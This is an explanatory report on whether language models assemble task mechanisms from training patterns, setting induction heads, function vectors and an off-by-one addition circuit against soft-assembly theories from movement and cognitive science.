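# Do language models assemble their functions on the spot from training patterns, and would that count as cognition?

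## What is the question, and what must one know about language models to follow it?

A large language model is a neural network that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next piece. Developers train it on an enormous body of text, and people then use it for tasks that nobody trained it to do. For example, given the line "1+1=3, 2+2=5, 3+3=?", a model can answer 7 instead of the usual 6. The line contains no explicit rule, but both of its completed sums are one too large, and so is the model's answer.

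Ye, Jia and Ren (2025), in *Function Induction and Task Generalization*, call this task off-by-one addition and think it is rare or absent in training text. Showing only two examples is a simplification, since Gemma-2, a Google model with nine billion parameters, got 33% of single-digit cases right after four examples and 86% after sixteen. The question is how the model gets the right answer. People who credit such models with reasoning and people who see only pattern matching can agree that 7 is correct while disagreeing about what happened inside the model to produce it.

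### Four hypotheses

The simplest account is retrieval, in which the model recalled a stored text or association. Puzzles with false sums circulate online, and the model may have learned in training to associate them with the number 7. If so, its success should depend on how often similar text occurred in training, and it should fail on unusual numbers. In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block imagined the extreme version, a machine that holds conversations by looking up every reply in a giant table. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, reject that picture for language models because the models produce text absent from their training data and can memorise only a limited amount. They take more seriously a subtler version, in which models handle cases similar to memorised examples but fail on less similar ones.

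According to the hypothesis of hard assembly, training built a mechanism before the task arose, and that mechanism does the same job whenever a prompt requires it. A ready-made routine for "find what was done to these results and do it again" would produce the 7. The same parts should then be active in every task that needs the routine, and disabling them should impair performance on all those tasks in the same way.

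The model may instead have one mechanism for adding numbers and another for increasing a result by one, and the prompt may have led it to combine them. This would be recombination, in which the model joins stored mechanisms in a new arrangement and each keeps its own function. If so, new pairings of familiar operations should often work, and each operation should also appear by itself in other tasks.

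Soft assembly, a term from research on bodily movement, goes further. The parts become organised for the present task, and what each part does depends on the context. A component that helps a model add one to a number in one prompt might do something quite different in the next, so its behaviour in one task should be a poor guide to its behaviour in another.

Hard assembly, recombination and soft assembly differ in whether the arrangement of parts existed before the prompt and whether the parts keep the same functions. Generality doesn't distinguish them, because even a fixed mechanism can perform a task-general computation, which is an internal operation that serves many different tasks, such as copying, binding a name to a property, or applying a rule. A photocopier, for example, copies new pages with machinery that doesn't change. Mixtures are also possible. A model could retrieve "3+3=6"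 and compute only the step of adding the extra 1.

### How a language model works

Models read text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, give the example of "unhappiness", which one common scheme splits into "un", "h" and "appiness". In pretraining, the model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every candidate for the next token:

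P(tokenᵢ | token₁, token₂, …, tokenᵢ₋₁)

An optimisation algorithm compares these probabilities with the token that actually followed and adjusts the model's weights to reduce the error. The weights are the numbers that set the strength of the model's internal connections. The training text often runs to trillions of words.

A language model's weights are set during training and stay fixed while people use it. A prompt changes only the activations, the numbers the network computes between input and output. So if a model assembles anything on the spot, it does so in its activations, using machinery that training has already put in the weights. In-context learning means picking up a task from examples in the prompt, as the model does with the false sums, without any change to the weights.

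Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a vector (a long list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers, which update them. The vector at each token's position, as it is updated, is called the residual stream. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) describes the stream as a shared communication channel. Each component reads from the stream, performs a computation and adds the result back. In simplified form, a component f turns the vector x into x + f(x). Because these results add up, any later component can directly read the output of an earlier one.

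The components are attention heads and feed-forward blocks, usually called MLP blocks. Attention heads move information between positions. In "The student chose the class because it was easy", for example, a head can bring information about "class" to the position of "it". MLP blocks transform the information at one position at a time, and each contains thousands of artificial neurons. Li and Subramani's five models had between 234 and 1,188 components, but between 229,376 and 350,208 MLP neurons.

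Attention matters for the four hypotheses because the network computes, for each prompt, how much each position draws on the others. The same weights can therefore route information differently for different inputs, so fixed weights alone are not enough to establish hard assembly.

Each pass through a language model's layers produces probabilities for the next token. The model adds one token to the text and runs again on the longer text. Writing out reasoning steps helps because intermediate results become input to later passes, which lets the model solve step-by-step problems that it couldn't solve in one pass. But the written steps are unreliable evidence of how the model reaches its answer. Millière and Buckner cite experiments in which the logical validity of the steps had surprisingly little to do with whether the final answer was correct.

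Training continues after pretraining. Developers fine-tune the model on examples of instructions and good responses, and they apply reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns a reward. The reward may reflect the preferences of human raters or, for models that write out reasoning, success on problems with checkable answers. Current chatbots have therefore learned from more than predicting internet text. Even if a model had been trained only to predict text, Millière and Buckner think it would be a mistake to conclude that it can do nothing except predict tokens. They call this mistake the redescription fallacy. We can know the objective a network was trained on without knowing what the network learned to do to meet it.

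### How researchers find causes inside a model

Researchers need a model's weights to look inside it. Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025) note in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* that the weights of many leading systems are unavailable outside the companies that made them. Much of the evidence on internals therefore comes from smaller, openly released models.

The least invasive method is to read the intermediate layers. Researchers record activations at some layer and train a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict a property from them. Keller and Eisenmann describe a probe that distinguished true statements from false ones with 94% accuracy, using layer 12 of Llama-3-8B, a small Meta model. A related technique uses the model's own output layer to turn a middle layer's vector into token probabilities, as if the computation had stopped there.

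Reading information from a model shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it. In *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models Part II*, Millière and Buckner (2024) compare this to throwing block letters into a pond. With good enough instruments, one might recover the word from the ripples, yet the pond does nothing with the word. To establish that a model uses the information, researchers have to interfere with the model's internal processing.

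Ablation is a blunt way to test what a part of a model does. Researchers disable the part, by setting its activity to zero or to its average value, and see what the model can no longer do. But a part may matter for many reasons at once. If removing an attention head ruins off-by-one addition, the head might supply the extra one, or it might only help the model to recognise digits.

Activation patching is more selective. Ye and colleagues ran their model on true sums (1+1=2, 2+2=4, 3+3=) and on false ones (1+1=3, 2+2=5, 3+3=). They then copied selected activity from the true-sum run into the false-sum run. If the answer changes from 7 to 6, the replaced activity was contributing to the extra one. Patching doesn't detect parts that behave the same in both runs, so this comparison can reveal what adds one but miss the parts that do ordinary addition, which both prompts need.

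The direction of copying also matters, as Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) explain in *How to use and interpret activation patching*. Copying a part's activity from a run that lacks the behaviour into a run that has it tests whether the part is necessary. Copying the other way tests whether the part is sufficient to restore the behaviour. If either of two heads can do a job alone, a test of necessity misses both, because knocking them out one at a time changes nothing. A test of sufficiency misses both when the job needs the two together, since restoring only one has no effect. Real models contain something like the first arrangement, with backup heads that compensate when researchers disable the usual ones. In one study the backup made up for about 70% of the lost effect, so an important head looked much less important than it was.

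Intervening on a network can also push it into states that it would never reach by itself. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) reports that this happens across a wide range of methods and can be harmless or harmful. One danger is that the patch produces the expected answer by activating a normally dormant pathway. Researchers disagree about how common that is in practice, according to the review of earlier work in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026).

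Researchers combine these tests to find a circuit, a small set of a model's parts and their connections that causes a given behaviour. A task may not have just one circuit. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) enumerated every candidate explanation for some very small networks and found that several circuits fitted the same behaviour, and that a single circuit could be interpreted in several ways. In larger models, Li and Subramani compared two automated search methods. For the same task, both methods selected on average only 23% of the components that either selected. The circuits that one of the methods found for two different tasks overlapped more, by 56%.

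If a model organises itself anew for each task, as soft assembly proposes, different prompts should use different circuits. Researchers do find different circuits, but Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) show in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* that this is not enough to establish soft assembly. They used a copying task, in which a model sees a sequence such as A B C D … A B C and must produce D, and varied only how common the tokens were in the training text. They extracted 75 circuits from five small models. The circuits for rare and common tokens looked different, yet each worked broadly on the other tokens too, and in all but the smallest model a shared core recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. The search had returned different samples from a set of interchangeable circuits. On a control task, where small networks used separate parts for two different rules, the same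 procedure detected the difference. The tests did not cover individual token positions or features inside a component, so specialisation could still exist at that level.

The extent of the problem seems to depend on the prompt. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of selected neuron groups in pretrained models and found that alternative circuits were common when the model was unsure of its answer and less common when it was confident. Researchers can also make the opposite error and treat several mechanisms as one. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) found that a circuit from one variant of a task can fail on another, which suggests that a single task label sometimes covers several mechanisms. Finding two different circuits is therefore little evidence of two mechanisms until someone has tested each circuit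 on the other's prompts.

### Same result, different method

The neuroscientist David Marr proposed in 1982 that one can study any information-processing system at three levels: what it computes, by what algorithm, and in what hardware. Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026), in *From cacophony to hierarchy*, illustrate the levels with sorting a list. The task is to put the items in order. Several algorithms can do this, and a laptop or a person with index cards could carry out any of them.

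Bubble sort and merge sort both turn the list 4, 2, 3, 1 into 1, 2, 3, 4, and they agree on every other list of numbers, but they use different steps. Bubble sort goes through the list, swapping any neighbours that are in the wrong order, and repeats this until nothing needs swapping. After one pass, it has 2, 3, 1, 4. Merge sort splits the list in half, sorts each half, and then merges them by repeatedly taking the smaller of the two front items. Just before the final merge, it has 2, 4 and 1, 3. For a thousand items, bubble sort can need about half a million comparisons, while merge sort needs fewer than ten thousand.

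Functional similarity means that two systems give similar outputs for similar inputs, including similar errors. Shared mechanism is the stronger claim that they reach those outputs by the same kind of internal steps and representations. The sorting programs are functionally similar but do not share a mechanism. Errors and timing can count as evidence about mechanism, as the interrupted sorts show, but two different algorithms may happen to make similar errors on the cases tested. Inferring mechanism from behaviour is no safer with people. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025) argues that psychologists long took certain human behaviour as a sign of symbolic algorithms in the mind, and that neural networks now behave similarly, which weakens the inference.

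The boundary between algorithm and hardware is hard to draw in a language model. Ku and colleagues place circuits at the level of implementation, with the artificial neurons as the hardware, while Keller and Eisenmann treat circuit analysis as a study of the algorithm. According to Millière and Buckner's 2026 survey, a circuit implements an algorithm if its internal states map onto the algorithm's variables so that changing a state has the effect that changing the corresponding variable should have. The match is usually approximate, and some circuits look more like a collection of rules of thumb than a single procedure.

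The four hypotheses all allow a model to output 7 for "3+3=?". They are competing claims about the level below the output, and correct answers help decide between them only where the hypotheses predict different successes and failures.

This report asks only about cognition, that is, whether any of these processes amounts to thinking, understanding or reasoning. Whether a model has experiences is a question about consciousness, and whether its interests should count in people's decisions is a question about moral status. Chandaria and colleagues treat intelligence and consciousness as separable in principle. In their illustrative calculations, the probability that current language models have the capacity for consciousness ranges from below 0.01 to roughly 0.8, depending on the theory one favours and how one reads the evidence, though they warn against treating this as an empirical range.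 A complete account of how a model reached 7 would not resolve much of that disagreement.

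## What does "soft assembly" mean, and can it apply to a language model?

The term "soft assembly" comes from research on how bodies move. Wiltshire, Euler and colleagues (2017) note in *Changes in Dimensionality and Fractal Scaling Suggest Soft-Assembled Dynamics in Human EEG* that speaking a single syllable can take as many as 70 muscles, some of which are also used in chewing. The muscles act together for one function and can then regroup for another. Movement scientists call such a temporary grouping a synergy.

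Kloos and Van Orden (2009) describe how soft assembly applies to cognition in *Soft-Assembled Mechanisms for the Unified Theory*. They credit the distinction between hard and soft assembly to Michael Turvey and Claudia Carello, who drew it in a 1981 article on ecological realism, a school of psychology that studies an organism and its surroundings together.

In Kloos and Van Orden's account, a hard-assembled mechanism lies dormant until a task activates it. It doesn't depend on the immediate context, so it should appear in much the same form across many contexts. A soft-assembled mechanism comes into existence only during action. Kloos and Van Orden give the example of a limb, which moves slightly differently each time a person repeats a movement. The repetitions resemble one another, but they think no context-free mechanism lies behind them. The same muscles, tendons and nerve tissue persist,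 but their organisation is new each time.

### Children at the balance scale

In their main example, a child predicts whether a bar resting on a pivot will tip left, tip right or stay level. The bar has four pegs on each side, with weights on some of them. The correct method is to multiply the number of weights on each side by their distance from the pivot and compare the products. In 1981 Robert Siegler sorted children's answers into four rules. Other experimenters changed details of the task and found children following different rules.

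Suppose there are two weights on the second peg to the left and one weight on the fourth peg to the right. The products are equal, so the bar stays level, but the rules give different predictions:

| Rule | What the child uses | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| I | Number of weights | Tips left |
| II | Number of weights, then distance if the numbers are equal | Tips left |
| III | Both, with a guess when they conflict | A guess |
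| IV | Weights × distance (4 against 4) | Stays level |
| Addition rule | Weights + distance (4 against 5) | Tips right |
| Distance rule | Distance only | Tips right |

Rules I to IV come from the standard task, which allows children only three answers. When experimenters let children adjust the weights and their positions, they could follow the addition rule instead. The standard task also lets children feel only how heavy the weights are. When they could feel how distance affects balance, they followed the distance rule and kept to it for some time despite contrary evidence.

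Feedback during the test also changed how likely children were to follow one of the four standard rules. When the arrangements were more varied and less balanced, some children formed very narrow rules. One child might learn that a single weight on the ninth peg balances nine weights on the first, extend this to any peg, and still not apply it to two weights on the same peg. Some changes had a milder effect. For example, children predicted more accurately when the two sides differed more.

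When the task changed, these children answered in a different way. Kloos and Van Orden argue that this counts against a single stable ability held back by poor memory or limited language, because children would then only do better or worse as the task changed. They cite a similar result with moving objects. Five-year-olds multiplied speed by time to estimate distance, but they added speed and distance to estimate time, and used distance alone to estimate speed.

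Another explanation is that children store several rules and the details of the task select one. Kloos and Van Orden object that psychologists can always add another stored component after seeing a new result, and that such models don't predict the next context effect. This is a fair complaint about models built after the fact, but soft assembly doesn't predict which rule children will follow in a new version of the task either. A child with several stored rules could also follow different rules in different versions of the task. Kloos and Van Orden themselves call context dependence consistent with soft assembly but not conclusive.

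### Self-organised criticality and its critics

For more direct evidence, Kloos and Van Orden turn to a proposed physical mechanism, self-organised criticality. The standard example is a sandpile. As grains fall one at a time, the pile steepens until its slope reaches a threshold, after which one more grain may do almost nothing or may start a large avalanche. The pile reaches this sensitive state without anyone adjusting it. They think the brain and body reach a similar state just before a response, when several responses are possible and the final details of the context, including the stimulus, determine which one occurs.

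They offer two kinds of evidence. One is that people can tell whether a picture shows a bird or a car as quickly as they can detect that there was a picture at all. They argue that categorising should take longer than detecting if the mind works through a fixed chain of steps. But a fixed mechanism that did both in parallel could produce the same result.

The other evidence concerns fluctuations in performance. Kloos and Van Orden show about 8,000 reaction times collected in one sitting of roughly three hours. The times drift, and the slow drifts are larger than the rapid fluctuations in a regular proportion. This pattern is 1/f noise, in which the power of the fluctuations at frequency f is roughly proportional to 1/f^α, with α usually between 0.5 and 1.5. It implies that the correlation between trials k apart falls off slowly:

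C(k) ∝ k^(−γ), with γ between 0 and 1

With γ = 0.5, the correlation between trials 100 apart is still a tenth of that between neighbouring trials. If the correlation halved with each trial instead, it would be close to zero within ten trials. Kloos and Van Orden take the slow decline as a sign that processes throughout the brain and body influence one another over many timescales.

Wagenmakers, Farrell and Ratcliff (2005), in *Human Cognition and a Pile of Sand*, had criticised an earlier version of this argument by Van Orden and two other colleagues. The earlier analysis fitted a straight line to a graph of the fluctuations, which assumes 1/f noise instead of testing for it. Wagenmakers and colleagues refitted the data from 30 participants, using nine statistical models with only short-lived correlations and nine that also allowed persistent ones. They found weak support for 1/f noise.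 They added that even clear 1/f noise wouldn't establish self-organised criticality, because other processes can generate it. They also argued that the theory yields few testable predictions without a specific model.

Kloos and Van Orden reply that a hard-assembled model, one made of separate components, can fit any one data set but needs new components whenever someone collects more data or measures something else. For example, researchers who recorded a repeated word and divided its sound into 90 frequency bands found 1/f noise in every band. Kloos and Van Orden argue that a hard-assembled model would need 90 sources for that noise. Their reply counts against hard-assembled models, but it doesn't include the specific model that the critics asked for.

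Later work has not settled the dispute. Simola, Zhigalov and colleagues (2017), in *Critical dynamics of endogenous fluctuations predict cognitive flexibility in the Go/NoGo task*, compared criticality, which should make people more flexible, with slowly fading memory, which can produce similar correlations but should make people less flexible. In a task where people had to respond to some signals and hold back on others, those with stronger long-range correlations made fewer mistaken responses, which favours criticality. But the review *Toward a Unified Analysis of the Brain Criticality Hypothesis* concludes that it remains unclear whether the brain has self-organised criticality.

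Wiltshire and colleagues point out that soft assembly and 1/f patterns can each occur without the other, and they looked for an additional marker. If many parts coordinate for a task, the brain's electrical activity should vary in fewer independent ways. They recorded this activity in 14 students who were judging whether pictured objects would fit in a shoebox. As predicted, their measure of this variation was lower just before a picture appeared than at rest, and lower still afterwards. But familiar pictures tended to raise it, while the researchers had predicted a further drop.

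### Brain parts with more than one use

In *Précis of After Phrenology* (2015), the psychologist Michael Anderson makes a related argument that parts of the nervous system that developed for one purpose take on others by joining different coalitions at different times. Anderson calls this neural reuse, and the coalitions "transiently assembled local neural subsystems", or TALoNs.

Reuse alone doesn't distinguish soft assembly from recombination, since a brain region could join many coalitions and do the same job in each. In *Neural Reuse and the Society of Mind*, Anderson goes further, proposing that the parts have no fixed input-output roles and instead constrain one another, bringing out some capacities and suppressing others. The blog post *Show Me the TALoN! (Thoughts on Raja & Anderson, 2019)* (2019) compares a part to a finger, whose contribution depends on whether the hand is grasping,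 pointing or punching.

The same post finds the evidence thin. Anderson's review of brain-imaging studies found that regions were active in many kinds of tasks, and that different tasks used different combinations of regions. But a "visual" task and a "language" task might share a step that psychologists haven't recognised, in which case the region is doing the same thing in both. The post also reports no experiments in which TALoNs explain neural activity better than existing ideas about brain networks.

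In *Building compositional tasks with shared neural subspaces*, Tafazoli, Bouchacourt and colleagues (2025) directly tested whether tasks share parts. Two monkeys saw images that varied in shape and colour, and answered by moving their eyes to one of four targets. In the shape task they judged shape and answered along one diagonal, while in the colour task they judged colour and answered along the other. A mixed task paired the colour judgement with the diagonal from the shape task.

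The researchers recorded neurons in five brain areas and trained classifiers to read colour from their activity. In the lateral prefrontal cortex, a region involved in controlling behaviour, a classifier trained on the colour task also worked in the mixed task, even though the monkeys were moving their eyes in different directions. A classifier trained on eye movements in the shape task worked in the mixed task too. On individual trials of the mixed task, the shared colour signal predicted the later response signal along the diagonal in use, but not along the other diagonal.

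The monkeys had to work out for themselves which task was in force. When the experiment moved from the shape task to the colour task and then to the mixed task, they had to discover that colour now mattered. As they did so, the classifier's accuracy in reading colour rose from 64% to 69%, while information about shape weakened.

These results look more like recombination than soft assembly, because the colour signal kept its function while its strength and its link to a response changed. But the monkeys had practised all three tasks for months, so the experiment shows them switching between known tasks rather than assembling a new one. The researchers also recorded activity without disabling or replacing it, which leaves the causal role of the signals less certain. In three of the other areas, colour information carried over only weakly and late, and in the striatum, a structure deep in the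 brain, it didn't carry over significantly.

Individual neurons responded to mixtures of colour, shape, response and other variables. A pattern across many neurons had the stable function, so someone studying the neurons one at a time could have missed it.

People can combine familiar rules to perform new tasks. The review *Cognitive Control* describes experiments in which participants received unfamiliar combinations of familiar rules and responded correctly on the first trial. Classifiers trained on activity in the lateral prefrontal cortex could recognise the component rules in both familiar and new combinations. Other brain areas may share less between tasks. In *Non-overlapping sets of neurons encode behavioral response determinants across different tasks*, Awan, Mushiake and Matsuzaka (2023) recorded from the medial prefrontal cortex of monkeys performing two versions of a reaching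 task, and found that separate sets of neurons encoded what determined the response in each version. A brain may therefore recombine the same components in one area and use separate neurons for each task in another, and a language model could also combine reuse with separate components.

### How far the idea applies to language models

A language model's behaviour depends heavily on its prompt, as the false sums showed, and each run produces its own pattern of activity. Both facts are only weak evidence for soft assembly, because a pocket calculator also gives different answers to different inputs, and its circuits go through a different sequence of states for each sum. A closer parallel to the balance-scale results would be a model that changed its method when only incidental details of the prompt changed. Even then, the model might be switching between stored methods.

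A model's fixed weights don't rule out soft assembly. In Kloos and Van Orden's example, a movement counts as soft assembled even though the muscles and nerves outlast it. A component with fixed weights always computes the same mathematical function of its input, but that function could contribute differently to different tasks, much as the same muscle does to speech and chewing.

A more important difference is variability. The limb Kloos and Van Orden describe moves differently on every repetition, while a model run twice on the same text produces the same activations, apart from small numerical variations. Chance usually enters only when the system picks the next token from the probabilities.

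A model also lacks a body in continuous contact with its surroundings. When experimenters unexpectedly pull on a speaker's jaw, the lips compensate during the word, and listeners can't hear a difference. A model can't respond to its surroundings this way within a single pass through its layers, because new information arrives only between passes, as tokens. This is true even of a model that uses tools, since it receives the results as text.

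Kloos and Van Orden criticised neural-network models of the mind for having too few timescales, typically one for changes in activity and another for changes in the connections. A language model in use has only the first, because its weights are fixed. They still expected neural networks to have a place in a theory of soft-assembled cognition.

Their full theory, which involves a living body and critical states, therefore doesn't carry over to language models. But the narrower claim that a component's function depends on context does make sense for them, and researchers can test it without finding 1/f noise or sandpile-like dynamics.

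In a 2026 Zenodo preprint, Sasman applies similar ideas directly to language models, describing them as "assembled automata, not hidden minds". An automaton is a device that moves from state to state according to fixed rules. (Klein (2025), in *What do language models model?*, also discusses transformers in terms of automata.) On Sasman's account, the prompt is a blueprint that configures a "Transient Cognitive Architecture" out of parts the model has already learned. A mechanism Sasman calls the Analogy Engine matches the relations in the prompt to reusable circuits. When a model's written reasoning points to one answer but the model gives another, Sasman attributes this to a change or collapse in the temporary architecture, not to a choice by the model.

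Sasman proposes experiments but reports no new results, so the account is untested. It also doesn't settle which kind of assembly is involved. It describes soft assembly only if the temporary architecture changes what the reusable circuits do; if their functions stay the same, it describes recombination. It predicts that models will rely more on structural patterns than on surface cues, but a fixed routine for detecting structure would produce the same result. Even if a model's functions are assembled, that doesn't imply it lacks a mind, since Kloos and Van Orden think human cognition is assembled too.

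### Observations that would tell the hypotheses apart

Because all three accounts allow correct answers, the more useful evidence comes from following the same parts through several tasks.

| Observation | Hard assembly | Recombination | Soft assembly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connections between the parts in use | The same whenever the routine is needed | New connections between familiar parts | Form for the present task |
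| Copying a part's activity from one task into another | Has the same effect | Has the same effect | Has an effect that depends on the task |
| Disabling a part | Causes the same kind of error in each task that uses it | Causes the same kind of error in each task that uses it | Causes different kinds of error in different tasks |
| Predicting behaviour on a new task from the parts' known jobs | Works if an existing routine covers the task | Works once the new arrangement is known | Fails until someone studies the parts in that task |

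Suppose a component supplies the extra one in "3+3=7" and is also active when a model names the day after Monday. Researchers could copy its activity from the sum into the question about days. If the answer changes from Tuesday to Wednesday, the component probably does the same job in both tasks, something like "go one further". If the answer stays the same, and disabling the component makes the model reply with a month, its job seems to differ between the tasks. The first result would count against soft assembly for that component, but it would fit both hard assembly and recombination. To tell those two apart, researchers would have to check whether the component connects to the rest of the model in the same way in both tasks.

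The size of the part being studied also affects the result. Within a single MLP block, one group of neurons might handle numbers while another handles days, so the block would seem to change jobs even though each group kept the same one. The monkey experiment shows the opposite risk of studying too small a part, since the stable job was visible only across a whole population of neurons. A claim of soft assembly therefore needs tests at more than one scale. Showing that a part contributes more to one task than to another isn't enough either, because it could be doing the same thing in both.

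The word "job" is also too loose. Because the weights are fixed, someone can always describe a component as having a single job that takes the context as an input, such as "add one if the text contains sums, and mark weekdays if it contains dates". Under such a description, no component ever changes its job, and soft assembly is impossible by definition. Researchers can avoid this by describing the job after studying a few tasks and then testing the description on new ones. If a short description keeps predicting what the component does, the job is stable. If every new task requires another clause, the description has the fault that Kloos and Van Orden found in hard-assembled models of the mind, which needed a new component for every new set of data.

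## How can a prompt make a model perform a task it was not trained on?

The simplest mechanism that researchers have found is copying. Suppose a story introduces a character named "Zorvath Pell" and later repeats the name "Zorvath". A language model will usually continue with "Pell", even if the name never occurred in its training text. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, explain this behaviour by pairs of attention heads in different layers. The head in the earlier layer copies information from each token to the next one, so the position of "Pell" comes to hold a record that "Zorvath" preceded it. The head in the later layer is an induction head, which matches the current token against such records. At the second "Zorvath" it therefore puts most of its attention on "Pell" and makes that token more probable. The general pattern is:

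[A][B] … [A] → [B]

The pattern holds whatever A and B are, so induction heads don't depend on a stored list of word pairs. They are a good example of hard assembly because they do the same copying wherever a text repeats itself.

Olsson and colleagues followed 34 transformers through training. Induction heads appeared during a short early period when the models also became much better at using earlier text to predict later text. Disabling the heads in small models removed much of that improvement. The researchers proposed that induction heads, including some that match similar rather than identical tokens, account for most in-context learning in models of every size, but their evidence for large models was mainly correlational.

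### Matching by meaning

A head can also match on a property more abstract than the token itself. In *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, Gao and Gao (2026) paired short sentences about pleasant experiences with the invented label "foo" and sentences about bad ones with "bar". After a dozen examples, a model labels a new complaint "bar", although nothing in its training connects complaints with that label.

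In the middle layers, about twenty heads write the class of each sentence (pleasant or unpleasant) at the position of the label that follows it. When the model reaches the new sentence, about ninety heads in later layers compare its class with those records and copy the labels that match. To test this account, Gao and Gao swapped the two labels throughout a prompt, which reversed the answer. In Qwen3-4B, a small model from Alibaba, changes in the content that the later heads copy accounted for 86% of the effect. Replacing one example sentence with a sentence of the other class also shifted the answer, but changes in the records that the later heads compare against accounted for over 80% of that effect. Replacing it with a different sentence of the same class made almost no difference.

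Gao and Gao conclude that in-context learning in this setting is retrieval, and they found no step that resembled fitting a rule. The model looks up the label in the prompt, not among associations memorised in training. Training supplies only the lookup mechanism, which works for many sentences and labels, so the result is evidence for hard assembly. Two other models, SmolLM3-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, used the same procedure with different attention heads.

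The lookup works only for classes that the model already represents. When the right label depended on the third letter of a word, or on whether a number was odd or even, more examples didn't help. When Gao and Gao wrote the missing class into the model's activations by hand, accuracy on these prompts rose from 50% to 71%. The models seem to have been able to use the distinction but unable to extract it from the text.

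### Function vectors

The answer is often not in the prompt, so copying can't be the whole explanation. For example, after "France: Paris, Korea: Seoul, Japan:", a model has to produce "Tokyo". In 2023 two research groups independently found that models carry a compact representation of the task from the examples to the new question.

Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, gave models a few examples, such as "Apple → Red, Lime → Green", and then an irrelevant query, "Plum →". They recorded the activations at the last arrow in a middle layer, then ran the model on "Corn →" with no examples and replaced the activations at its arrow with the recorded ones. Because the recording came from a different query, it couldn't simply contain the answer for corn. Across 18 tasks, the models kept 80–90% of the accuracy they had with examples. With neither examples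 nor recorded activations, they reached only 10–20%.

The inserted vector could override the prompt. When the prompt's examples were for choosing the last item of a list, but the vector came from prompts for choosing the first, the model gave the first item in 78% of cases.

Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, looked for the heads that produce this representation. For each task, they averaged every head's output at the last token over many prompts with correct examples. They then shuffled the answers in the examples, so that no rule connected questions to answers, and replaced one head's output at a time with its average from the correct prompts. Some replacements made the right answer much more probable. The function vector for a task t is the sum of the average outputs of the heads with the largest effects across tasks:

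v(t) = Σ ā(h, t), summed over the selected heads h

Ten of the 448 heads in GPT-J, an open model with six billion parameters, were enough. Todd and colleagues added the vector to the residual stream about a third of the way through the layers, in prompts that contained no examples. On questions that the models could answer when given ten examples, average accuracy across six tasks rose from 5.5% to 57.5% in GPT-J, and from 8.2% to 83.8% in Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters. The vectors also worked in ordinary sentences. With the antonym vector, GPT-J completed "When I think of the word 'x', it usually means" with the opposite of x 68% of the time, up from almost never.

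Adding the vector in the late layers had much less effect, which suggests that later computation has to act on it. Todd and colleagues therefore describe it as triggering a procedure, much as a program can call a function by name. The vector doesn't explain how the model finds an antonym or a capital. Many of these tasks are also less new than they look, because a model that has learned the capitals of countries only has to infer from the prompt that it should name one. The last step may then be ordinary retrieval, with "Tokyo" coming from an association stored during training.

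The vector itself is not a single stored item that the prompt looks up. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up*, blocked attention so that the last token could draw on only one example at a time, and obtained a separate vector vᵢ for each example. A weighted sum reproduced the full vector closely:

v ≈ w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₙvₙ

The reconstructed vector also had most of the original's effect on answers. The heads gave more weight to examples that could illustrate only one task than to ambiguous ones, and this difference grew when the model could compare the examples. The model therefore assembles the task representation from the prompt, but it seems to use the same routine across tasks. Describing the task representation as a vector that adds the same content to every question may be too simple. *Capturing In-Context Learning Dynamics with Task Operators* (2026) proposes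 an operation that also rescales the existing activations, so that its effect depends on the question.

If models recombine stored operations, adding and subtracting function vectors might produce a vector for a new task. Todd and colleagues tried this with lists such as "Italy, Russia, China, Japan, France", where the model had to name the capital of the last country:

v(last, capital) = v(last, copy) + v(first, capital) − v(first, copy)

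With this method, GPT-J answered correctly 60% of the time, compared with 32% when given ten ordinary examples and 15% when given a vector extracted from the task itself. But when the task was to translate the last word of a list into French, the method was only 6% accurate, compared with 45% for ten examples. Choosing an item and transforming it seem to be separable for some tasks but not others.

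Research on function vectors also changed the assessment of induction heads. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) disabled induction heads and the heads that produce function vectors in 12 models with 70 million to seven billion parameters. Removing the function-vector heads greatly reduced accuracy on tasks with ten examples. In models with over a billion parameters, removing induction heads reduced accuracy little more than removing random heads did, as long as the researchers kept the heads that scored highly as both kinds. Olsson and colleagues had measured how much a model's predictions improve between the 50th and 500th token of a text. On that measure, induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads in most of the models.

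The two mechanisms are related, though. Many heads behaved as induction heads early in training and later produced function vectors. Yin and Steinhardt never saw the opposite change. They speculate that learning to copy helps a model develop the more abstract mechanism.

### Off-by-one addition

Naming a capital takes one operation, but off-by-one addition needs two, an ordinary sum and a further "+1". Ye and colleagues traced the second operation through Gemma-2 9B and propose that the model works as follows:

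1. At the "=" of each example, the early layers draft the ordinary answer. For 1+1, the draft is 2.
2. The next token is 3, which doesn't match the draft. Heads that attend to the previous token register the mismatch at the position of the 3.
3. At the last "=", another group of heads collects this information from the earlier answers and writes "+1" into the residual stream.
4. Heads in the last two layers combine the "+1" with the draft answer for 3+3, which is 6, and the model outputs 7.

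This mechanism, which Ye and colleagues call function induction, resembles an induction head but carries forward an operation instead of a token. The evidence is best for the third step. When they replaced the outputs of six function-induction heads with the outputs of the same heads on true sums, accuracy on off-by-one addition fell from 86% to 0%, and the model gave the ordinary sum every time. Replacing six random heads had little effect. The claim that the model drafts the ordinary sum is more of an inference, because they concentrated on attention heads and left the role of the MLP blocks for later work.

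The model's ordinary addition was unaffected, so it can't have been recalling each false answer whole or doing off-by-one addition with a single procedure that has no separable parts.

Several heads produce the "+1" together. Ye and colleagues took the heads' outputs from the false sums and added them to prompts that involved no addition, such as "2=2, 3=?". For an input x, one head promoted x+1, another suppressed x−1, a third promoted all digits larger than x, and a fourth suppressed x itself. The combined effect of nine heads was to add one to the input.

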